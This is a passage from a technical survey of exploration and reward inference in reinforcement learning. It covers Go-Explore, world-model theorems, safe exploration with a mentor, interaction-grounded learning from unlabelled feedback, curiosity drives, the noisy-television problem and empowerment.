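These bounds are too large to be useful if every possible image counts as a separate state. A grid of 8 by 8 black or white squares has 2⁶⁴ possible images, about 18 billion billion, and the bound squares that number. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) studies environments in which weighted sums of a short list of d features determine what happens next and what reward follows. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives the number of episodes needed in this setting as about d³H⁶/ε². With 10 features and the same horizon and shortfall as before, this is 62.5 million episodes, regardless of the number of states.

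*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that exploring without a reward is no harder than exploring with one in such linear environments. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the approach to kernel methods, which can represent curved relationships as well as straight ones. These results depend on having suitable features. Steier warns that applying the linear bounds to whatever features a deep neural network learns can create false confidence, and recommends testing the fit on data the agent has not used.

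An agent with a camera may have to find the underlying states for itself. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) poses this problem with a "diabolical" version of the lock, which has 100 steps, ten actions and observations made of many numbers. An agent acting at random would open it with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. According to Jin and colleagues, the paper's method identifies the hidden states and learns to reach each of them, but requires every state to be reachable with a substantial probability.

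### Returning to promising states

Systematic coverage is impractical in most video games, so researchers have looked for methods that need less experience because they avoid starting from scratch on every attempt. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) introduced Go-Explore, a family of algorithms designed to correct two faults in earlier methods. In "detachment", the agent finds a promising area but later loses the ability to return to it. In "derailment", the agent has learned the way back but rarely gets there because it keeps taking random actions. Suppose an agent has learned the first 19 choices of the 20-step lock but acts at random a tenth of the time. It makes a wrong choice on 5% of steps, so it reaches the last step in only 38% of attempts. With 100 learned steps, it would get through them all in 0.6% of attempts.

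Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited, together with the best route it has found to each. To keep the archive small, it groups similar states into "cells". For Atari games, it shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image, and screens that then look identical share a cell. The algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those that look promising, for instance because it has seldom visited them.
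2. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, usually by reloading a saved state of the game.
3. It takes random actions from there, for up to 100 steps in the Atari games.
4. It stores any new cells, and replaces an old route if it has found one that is shorter or scores higher.

An agent that returned to its furthest point in the lock and then made one random choice would need 40 attempts on average. Random action is therefore adequate if the agent doesn't have to start from the beginning each time. After exploring, Go-Explore trains a policy to imitate its best recorded runs, with some randomness added so the policy can handle small disturbances. These recordings replace the human demonstrations that such training normally needs.

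In 2020, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human player. It averaged 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same test conditions. It also learned to put an object on a chosen shelf with a simulated robot arm, succeeding in 99% of trials. A standard algorithm had found no reward on this task in a billion frames, and neither had one that received a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells.

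Unlike an unaided agent, Go-Explore was given the score and could reload the game at will. A robot in a kitchen cannot reload an earlier state. When the researchers defined the cells by room, position and keys held, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. Another version, which used a goal-conditioned policy to return to cells instead of reloading, averaged 97,728 with the same hand-chosen features.

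Later work has mostly changed how the agent chooses where to return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a method that uses a learned world model to predict which goal would leave the agent best placed to explore. In *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024), a large pretrained model chooses the state to return to, instead of hand-written rules. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) criticises that model's criterion for a promising state as ill-defined. Its system uses a global summary to pick a state, then makes several attempts from there, guided by a local summary that it updates after each attempt. Both systems rely on pretrained language models, so their success doesn't show what an agent could do with its own experience alone.

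### What a capable agent must have learned

Reward-free exploration builds an explicit model of the world, whereas Go-Explore can manage with a list of places and routes. Roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent cannot avoid learning a model if it can reach a wide enough range of goals. The theorem makes these assumptions:

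- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state, and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A goal might be to reach a charger and then press a switch, or to do either that or something else.

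Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then compute an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a heater works 70% of the time. An examiner asks the agent to bring about either at most k successes or more than k successes in the next 100 uses of the heater. The agent's first action must be to commit to one of these outcomes by pressing the button for "at most k" or the button for "more than k". It can't change how often the heater works, so it can only choose the likelier outcome. A good agent chooses "more than k" at k = 50 and "at most k" at k = 90. The examiner raises k until the agent's choice switches, which happens near 70, and can then infer the heater's success rate from the switching point.

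For a perfect agent and P = ½, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound at n = 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that learned from random moves in an environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

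The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For agents with longer goals, the theorem establishes that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan or could apply it to anything else. The theorem also does not give the agent an objective, because every goal in the proof comes from outside the agent.

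Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below ½. The goals in this version refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without detecting that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not have a model of the underlying world. For example, if every state looks the same, the agent may have learned nothing about how the states differ. An agent that has only its own observations can check only goals about observations, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will learn about the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent that does well on average at certain prediction tasks must have a memory that separates histories calling for different predictions.

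### Mistakes the agent cannot undo

The methods and theorems so far assume that the agent can recover from anything. Jin and colleagues' episodes restart, Go-Explore reloads the game, and Richens and colleagues' environment always offers a way back. A robot that falls down a stairwell may have no way back. Suppose one door leads permanently to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and another leads permanently to a room that gives nothing. If the doors look alike, the agent can only guess, as with the two buttons that clicked alike, and it can never make up the loss if it guesses wrong. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that, because of such traps, no algorithm can guarantee without further assumptions that its average shortfall per step will shrink to zero.

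A weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it, because nothing better is available there. Yet Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that meets this standard in every computable environment will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself.

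An agent that has walked along a cliff edge ten times and gained nothing might decide never to do it again. But in some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, the eleventh walk leads to maximum reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that world. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, it has to keep returning to the cliff. If each walk has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving k walks is 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% after 100 walks, less than 1% after 500 and zero in the limit. The agent can avoid this only if the danger becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to reach dangerous places.

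The proof assumes that the true environment does not offer nearly maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. It does not show when the disaster would happen, and it applies only to agents that do not rule out any computable world. People do rule some out. One of Cohen and colleagues wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely, but he never had a safe way to find out.

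AIXI, the theoretical agent that weighs all computable hypotheses, may also stop exploring. In Cohen and colleagues' simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, or possibly 0 forever. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, versus 0.5 for never trying it. But after the action has failed at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying it and never finds out whether it later starts giving 1.

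To explore dangerous places and survive, an agent needs some other source of information about the dangers, such as a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it expects to learn a lot from this. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where traps gave a reward of −30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. When it acts on its own, Mentee can still enter a trap if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

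*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this second result to environments with infinitely many states and no resets, for agents that can transfer what they learn between similar states. Both results require a person who is available and knows what is safe. The actions the mentor chooses are demonstrations, so the agent no longer learns from its own observations and actions alone.

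Resets let an agent make fatal mistakes and learn from them. In a simulator they take almost no effort, but someone must build the simulator and make sure its dangers match the real ones. Outside a simulator, someone must pick the robot up, repair it and put it back. People also decide when an episode ends, which can reveal something about the objective. If supervisors always stop a robot when it breaks a plate, they are in effect telling it not to break plates.

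A cautious agent needs less human attention while it is running, but people have to specify the caution beforehand. Cohen and colleagues list several forms of caution, including penalizing risk, planning for the worst case within a range of plausible models, and avoiding actions that might prevent a return to the current state. Obeying a safety constraint need not require much more data, as the title of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) states. However, someone still has to define what counts as unsafe.

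An agent that doesn't yet know its objective will struggle to do this for itself, because a trap under one objective may be the goal under another. Staying at "roasting" forever would be wrong for a living room but right for a kiln. The rule of keeping a way back is the easiest to apply without knowing the objective, since it depends only on which states the agent can reach. However, it also rules out any task that requires a permanent change, such as firing a pot or cooking an egg.

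## Recognising a reward among unlabelled signals

Thorough exploration is not enough if an agent doesn't recognise the rewards it finds. A person watching a robot may frown, a reader may click on a headline, and a brain implant may record a new pattern of activity. Each reaction carries some information about whether the agent did well, but nobody tells the agent which reactions mean success. Even a click doesn't always mean that the reader liked the article. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti et al., 2022) cites a study in which online news readers, 15% of the time, clicked on articles they strongly disliked.

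Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, turned this into a formal problem. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent observes a context, such as the brain activity of someone who wants to pick up a cup.
2. It chooses one of K actions, such as a movement of a prosthetic arm.
3. The environment generates a reward of 1 (success) or 0 (failure), which the agent never sees.
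4. The agent receives a feedback vector, a list of numbers such as a second brain recording.

The agent must find the policy with the highest success rate. Each round is separate, so an action has no effect on the next context. The agent has to learn what a reward looks like, whereas in the monitored environments described earlier it could recognise any reward it observed but sometimes missed one.

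### How the agent can score its own feedback

A learning method has to assume some link between feedback and reward. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, give an example where the feedback only repeats the context and the action. The agent already knew both, so any rule for assigning rewards would fit its data equally well. This is true even if the reward depends only on the context and the action, and so could be calculated from the feedback.

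The 2021 paper assumes that the feedback depends on the context and action only through the reward. A user who nods at right answers must nod in the same way whatever the question was and whatever the agent replied. The agent then looks for a decoder, a function that gives each feedback vector a score between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the hidden reward. Suppose a decoder gives an average score of ψ₁ to feedback from successes and ψ₀ to feedback from failures. Under the assumption, these averages are the same for every policy, so a policy π with success rate V(π) gets an average score of

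ψ₀ + V(π)·(ψ₁ − ψ₀)

An agent that simply maximised this score could pick a decoder that scores everything as 1. Instead, it maximises its lead over a policy that its designers know to be bad, usually random choice:

Lead = [V(π) − V(random)]·(ψ₁ − ψ₀)

A poor decoder shrinks the differences between policies but keeps the policies in the right order, as long as ψ₁ is larger than ψ₀. If ψ₁ is smaller, the decoder decodes success as failure, and the order reverses.

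### Telling a reward from its opposite

In the 2021 paper's main experiment, the agent sees a handwritten digit and has to name it. It then receives an image of a handwritten 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, without knowing what either image means. The agent could easily sort the feedback into two clusters by appearance, but it cannot learn from the data which cluster means success. Its observations would be the same in a world where 0 meant success and the right response to a picture of a 7 was any digit except 7.

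The designers have to break the tie with a fact from outside the data, which here is that random guesses are right only 10% of the time. Random guessing produces a 1 in only 10% of rounds, so the rarer cluster, the 1s, must be success. The formula gives the same answer. Perfect naming with the correct decoder has a lead of (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while always naming a wrong digit with the decoder reversed has a lead of (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. An agent that maximises its lead therefore chooses the correct pair. For this to work, the correct lead must exceed the random policy's success rate by some margin η, which is 0.8 here. With only two possible answers, random guesses are right half the time, so both leads are 0.5 and the agent can't tell which pair is correct.

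An agent cannot always identify the reward by looking for a rare cluster. Suppose success produces an image of a 3, while failure produces any of the other nine digits with equal probability. If the agent guesses at random, each digit appears 10% of the time. Any of the ten digits could play the role of the 3, which gives ten versions of the problem. Xie and colleagues proved that an agent that first groups the feedback by appearance, without regard to its own actions, must fail in at least one of them. Their method can still succeed because it also tests how much a policy can change each digit's frequency. A policy that always names digits correctly raises the share of 3s to 100%, but no policy can raise the share of another digit above about 11%, the level reached when every answer is wrong.

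Their online algorithm, E2G, works as follows:

1. The agent takes a random action and records the context, action and feedback.
2. It searches for the policy and decoder that together have the largest lead on its random data. To estimate how a policy would have scored, it uses the rounds in which the random action happened to match the policy's choice.
3. Once it has enough data to be confident that the decoder is not reversed, it follows its best policy for a number of rounds, then returns to the first step. These stretches get longer over time.

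Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total expected shortfall against the best policy after T rounds is at most

K^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/Δ + 2K²/η²

where Δ is the difference ψ₁ − ψ₀ for the best decoder. The second term comes from the initial period of pure exploration. The first grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per round falls by a factor of ten for every thousandfold increase in T.

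With 60,000 random guesses, the agent learned to name 82.2% of new digits correctly. An agent that saw the true reward for each of its guesses reached 85.6%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%. Not seeing the reward reduced accuracy by about three percentage points, less than the typical variation between runs.

### Feedback that depends on the action or the user

In many applications the feedback contains more than the reward. For example, when someone imagines a number and then sees the agent's guess on a screen, their brain activity reflects the number on the screen as well as whether it was right. In an example from Xie, Saran and colleagues, the feedback is the agent's answer, plus one if the answer was correct, wrapping from ten back to one. A perfect policy then produces all ten feedback values equally often, just as random guessing does, so it scores no higher than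 random guessing under any decoder. An agent that always answers 4 gets the feedback "4" in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% under random guessing. The original method would therefore rate this useless policy above the perfect one.

The 2022 paper lets the feedback depend on the action in any way, but still requires that, once the action and reward are fixed, it does not depend on the context. The agent learns a separate decoder for each action. It also learns to predict the reward from the context, and looks for a predictor f and a decoder ψ whose outputs rise and fall together. For an action that succeeds with probability ρ, their covariance, which measures how far they do so, is

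ρ(1 − ρ)·(f₁ − f₀)·(ψ₁ − ψ₀)

where the subscripts again mark averages over successes and failures. Reversing both functions leaves this unchanged, so the ambiguity between a reward and its opposite returns once for each action. To resolve it, the designers must know, for every action, a policy under which that action is clearly right less than half the time, or clearly right more than half the time.

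In a simulated brain-scanning task with three possible numbers, the new method identified the number correctly 89% of the time with 1% noise in the feedback and 64% with 10% noise, while the original method stayed at chance. Across 271 classification datasets, the new method averaged 36% accuracy, against 16% for the original method and 58% for a learner with true rewards. It reached 50% on the 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples, which suggests that much of the gap with the true-reward learner comes from a lack of data.

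People also differ in how they show approval. Maghakian and colleagues let the feedback depend on the context, which includes the user, but assume that each user shows satisfaction in the same way for all content. The agent can no longer pool reactions across users, so it tries to guess its own action from the user and the feedback. Suppose it shows a reader one of ten articles at random, and the reader likes only one of the ten. A reaction that this reader gives only when pleased identifies the article with certainty, while a sign of indifference leaves the other nine equally likely, at about 11% each.

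The general rule follows from Bayes' rule. If failures make up more than half of all rounds under random choice, then learning that a round failed can at most double the probability of any action:

P(action | failure) = P(failure | action)·P(action)/P(failure) ≤ 2·P(action)

So if the feedback more than doubles an action's probability, the round was not a failure. In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, where half the users gave every word the opposite meaning, the method separated the users and the words into the correct groups.

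The method did poorly on an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. People ignore most recommendations, so strong dislike, like success, is rare, and both depend on what the agent shows. The method treated some dislikes as successes, and dislikes rose by about a third compared with the service's hand-designed reward. Maghakian and colleagues then added a third hidden state, for indifference, and told the agent about one signal that definitely meant dissatisfaction. This version performed about as well as the hand-designed reward, but it requires someone to know what at least one reaction means.

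Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave the first guarantee for feedback that depends on the user or context in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. They noticed that a strict cut-off, like the doubling rule, can turn a small estimation error into a large error in the decoded reward, so they replaced it with a gradual slope that never overestimates the reward and is accurate for the best action. The guarantee requires that, in every context, choosing at random succeeds less than half the time and at least one action stands out. The bound on the total shortfall again grows as T^(2/3).

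In the digit test, the agent saw an image of the next digit up after a correct answer and the next digit down after a wrong one. An image of a 3 therefore meant success if the agent had been looking at a 2 and failure if it had been looking at a 4. The agent still reached 90% accuracy. With the same method, an agent also learned from written reactions to choose the best of five answers to a question, although a language model wrote the reactions instead of real users.

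These methods all treat each round as separate, but a chatbot may ask several questions before the user reacts to its final answer. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to such sequences. The feedback may depend on the context and the final state, but not on the route the agent took. The agent first learns to reach each possible final state, then tries random actions there and decodes the reactions. This extra exploration weakens the guarantee, and the total shortfall grows as T^(3/4). On a set of restaurant and film bookings, the agent's average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1.

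The sequences create a new ambiguity when every action in a final state has the same expected reward, for example when a conversation has gone so wrong that no reply would help. The reactions then contain no contrast between actions, so the agent can't tell whether the state is good or should be avoided. The designers have to supply the value of such states, for example by giving "I don't know" a value of 0.

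### Leaks, common success and changing reactions

All these methods require knowing what the feedback can depend on. Maghakian and colleagues note that the problem becomes intractable if the feedback can depend on the context and action together in an arbitrary way. Even occasional dependence on the context can cause problems. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) repeated the original digit task but sometimes replaced the feedback with an image that depended on the digit shown. A wrong answer about a 4 could then produce an image of a 1, which normally meant success.

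Their method doesn't require the original assumption to hold exactly. It looks for the decoded reward R that comes closest to satisfying it, by minimising

I(Y; X, A | R) − β·I(X, A; R)

Here X, A and Y are the context, action and feedback, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term is small if the feedback reveals little about the context and action beyond the decoded reward. The second, weighted by β, makes the decoder less sensitive to noise. The learned decoder may again have its rewards reversed, so the agent picks the version in which random guessing mostly fails. Without noise, the method's accuracy was 82%, the same as the original's. When 10% of the feedback was corrupted, accuracy fell to between 65% and 74%, depending on the type of corruption, but the method still did better than the original at every noise level tested.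 Results varied widely between runs.

When success is common, the agent can make a more serious error and end up trying to fail. Suppose random choices succeed 80% of the time. The correct policy and decoder have a lead of (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2, while the worst policy with a reversed decoder has a lead of (0 − 0.8) × (−1) = 0.8, so the agent would prefer the worst policy. It could not detect the error from the feedback. The designers could prevent this by telling it that success is common, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know how often random actions succeed.

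Knowing how often each outcome occurs can replace labels in other settings too. *Learning from Label Proportions in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2017) describes a system for spelling words with brain signals. Its designers arranged the stimuli so that the decoder could learn from known proportions of each type of response. Thirteen people used it without the usual calibration session, and it spelled 84.5% of characters correctly.

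People may also change how they react as the agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. The dog's behaviour in the first two attempts was bad, alright or good. In the third, every dog took the same "alright" route, which was safe but too long. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the dog's first step an average of 9.8 if it had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. On average, then, they rewarded the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour.

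This breaks the assumption that a given reward always produces the same kind of feedback. An agent that learned to decode reactions while acting at random could misread them once it became competent. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest treating feedback as a measure of how an action compares with the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 6 and 10. The middle route should get about +5 when the agent usually takes the worst one, and about −4 when it usually takes the best. Their algorithm, COACH, makes actions more or less likely accordingly, and a real robot learned five behaviours with it. But COACH is given feedback already labelled as positive or negative, so it doesn't solve the problem of unlabelled reactions. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) likewise treats the person's reward as fixed, but allows their reactions to change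 with their understanding of the task and with the agent's policy.

### Feedback as evidence of a teacher's intention

In interaction-grounded learning, the agent looks for a statistical pattern and doesn't need to know why people react as they do. It could instead assume that a teacher is reacting to communicate a goal. Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, calls this goal a "latent intention", which the teacher can convey only indirectly, through rewards, instructions or other signals. Under this assumption, even an explicit reward is imperfect evidence of what the teacher wants. The agent needs a model of the teacher, which is hard to learn because the agent sees the teacher only in a few unusual situations. Hansen suggests that an agent similar enough to its teacher could use a model of itself instead.

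*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to infer a teacher's preferences from what the teacher says. It represents the preferences as a set of weights on features of the task, and the learner starts with a probability for each possible set. After each attempt, the learner updates those probabilities using the teacher's comments. For example, "Good job" makes positive weights on the features of that attempt more likely.

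*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes work by Lopes, Grizou and their colleagues in which the learner doesn't know what the teacher's symbols mean. A symbol might mean "correct" or "incorrect", or name the action the learner should have taken. The learner estimates the task, the teacher's way of giving feedback and the meaning of the symbols all at once.

A small example shows how this can settle the sign without any assumption about rarity. Five rooms stand in a row, and a robot in room 2 or room 4 can move left or right. The teacher says "ba" when the robot moves towards room 3 and "ga" when it moves away. Random moves are correct half the time, so neither sound is rarer. But if the robot assumes that the goal is a single room, "ga" cannot mean "correct", because the goal would have to be both to the left of room 2 and to the right of room 4. "Ba" must mean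 "correct", and the goal is room 3. If the only possible goals were rooms 1 and 5, however, any pattern of sounds that fitted one goal would also fit the other with the meanings reversed. The robot therefore relies on an assumption about which goals a teacher might have, as the digit task relied on the 10% success rate, and the robot's designers have to supply this assumption too.

Today's language models start with much stronger assumptions about what people mean. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has a model reread its past conversations and classify each user reply as positive or negative, using general cues such as "no", "undo" and "yes". *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) learns from the reply directly, without classifying it first. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the model recalculates the probability of each word in its earlier answer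 as if it had already seen the complaint. Training then makes each word more or less likely according to how its probability changed. Neither method needs new labels, but both rely on what the model has already learned from human text.

Understanding a reaction doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn much from it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the content of users' follow-up messages in two large collections of real conversations. This improved answers to short questions written for a test, but not to longer and more complex ones. A missing reaction is even harder to interpret, because someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or may not have needed to copy it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore treats a copy as the result of both liking an answer and choosing to react.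 If users copy only a fifth of the answers they like, an agent that counts every uncopied answer as a failure will misjudge four-fifths of the answers they liked.

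## Built-in drives and goals the agent sets itself

When nobody reacts to an agent and its environment provides no reward, the agent can still be driven by an intrinsic reward that it computes from its own experience. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) divides these drives into two families. Knowledge-based drives reward the agent for encountering things that its world model predicts wrongly or for improving that model. Competence-based drives concern control, and reward the agent for reaching goals it has set itself.

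### Curiosity as prediction error

The simplest knowledge-based drive rewards surprise. The agent predicts what it will observe next, acts, and receives a reward equal to its error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, compute the reward as

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers called features, and f is the agent's prediction of those features. An agent that has never used a heater might predict that the temperature will stay at 0, see it rise to 1, and get a reward of 1. Once it has learned what the heater does, using it brings no reward, so the agent has to find something else it can't yet predict.

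The agents' performance depended on which features they predicted. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details made up most of the error. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well. So did "inverse dynamics" features, which come from training a network to identify the agent's action from the images before and after it. These features mostly capture what the agent can immediately affect.

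Burda and colleagues trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never saw the score, which the researchers used only to evaluate them. They also received no signal when a game ended, because that signal can reveal the objective. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will get a high score.

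Curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse dynamics features and in 70% with random features. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. In two-player Pong, an agent that controlled both paddles learned to rally for so long that the game software broke down.

In Breakout, curiosity can produce good play because each brick the ball destroys makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing resets the wall to a pattern the agent has seen many times, so the agent learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers often build games so that players progress by finding new things. But in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play, which is already a low standard. A curious agent also has no lasting reason to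 pursue a score. If the events that earn points become predictable, its reward for causing them disappears.

### The noisy-television problem

A curious agent that is rewarded for prediction error gets little reward from a new corridor after a few visits, because it learns what to expect there. But some things stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is ½ and the squared error is ¼ every time, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for watching it.

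Burda and colleagues tested this trap in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the farthest one. An agent trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the reward consistently. The agent produced this noise itself by changing the channel, and inverse dynamics features should filter out only noise that has nothing to do with the agent.

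Even in a world without randomness, an agent can have errors it cannot reduce because its model is too simple, its learning algorithm is poor or its sensors miss part of the state.

A better drive would reward the agent only for what it can learn. Information gain does this by subtracting the noise from the total uncertainty:

Information gain = H(next observation) − H(next observation | true model)

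H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The second term is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world worked. A closed box that is equally likely to contain a red or a blue ball has one bit of total uncertainty and no noise, so the agent gains one bit by opening it and nothing by opening it again. The random screen also has one bit of total uncertainty, but all of it is noise, so the agent never gains anything by watching it.

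Laurent Orseau developed this idea for theoretical agents that, like AIXI, weigh every computable hypothesis about their environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes two versions. The entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected value of −log ξ, where ξ is the probability its mixture of hypotheses assigned to what it observed. The information-seeking agent maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which hypothesis is true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two coincide in deterministic environments, but that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from working out which environment it is in.

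### Disagreement and learning progress as remedies

A working program cannot calculate information gain exactly. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, approximate it by training several models on the same task and measuring how much their predictions differ:

D = (1/(K − 1)) · Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

K is the number of models, μₖ is the prediction of model k, and μ̄ is the average prediction. In places the agent has not explored, the models differ because they started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. With more data, their predictions converge, even for a random event, because they all approach its average. If each model has independently watched the random screen n times, the expected disagreement is 1/(4n). After 100 viewings it is 0.0025, while the prediction error is still 0.25.

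Their agent, Plan2Explore, works as follows:

1. It trains a world model on the images it has collected so far, along with five small models that predict the next step.
2. It imagines courses of action inside the world model, and trains a policy to reach situations where the five models disagree.
3. It follows that policy in the environment, adds the new images to its records and repeats the process.
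4. When people later supply a reward function, it trains a new policy for that reward in imagination.

These are the two phases of reward-free exploration, but without its guarantees. Because the agent plans, it can head for places it expects to be new. An ordinary curious agent finds out that something is surprising only after it has happened, when it is already less surprising.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks with simulated bodies, using only camera images. Without any further practice, it almost matched Dreamer, an agent that received the task's reward throughout training, and it did better at making a one-legged robot hop. A Dreamer agent trained to make a simulated cheetah run forward did no better than random exploration when the task changed to running backward or doing flips, while Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks. In each case, however, people chose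 the final task.

These tasks contained no noisy television, so the claim that disagreement resists noise rests mainly on mathematics. In theory, a source of noise stops attracting the agent only once the agent has enough data. Until then, the agent treats every new source as worth investigating, and on a busy street it would keep finding more.

An older remedy is to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error from one period to the next. An agent whose error on some activity drops from 0.5 to 0.3 receives a reward of 0.2, but its error on the random screen stays at 0.25, so it receives no reward there. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases a new exploration method on this principle, citing evidence that people also monitor their own progress. It still describes robust exploration amid such distractions as an open problem.

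Measured errors fluctuate, so an agent has to average over many attempts to tell real progress from luck. It may also give up on a difficult task too early. For example, an agent that sees only whether the 20-step lock described earlier has opened will measure no progress until the lock opens, so before then it can't distinguish the lock from noise.

Researchers still use these drives to gather data. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) lists Plan2Explore among current approaches and uses a world model's curiosity signal to guide a robot towards experiences that will improve its vision. The robot's designers set the goal of better vision, though the robot chooses where to look.

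### Empowerment

An agent could also seek control instead of surprise. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later sense. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. The formula is

Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

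Empowerment is the maximum mutual information, I, between the agent's action or sequence of actions, A, and what it senses afterwards, S′. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

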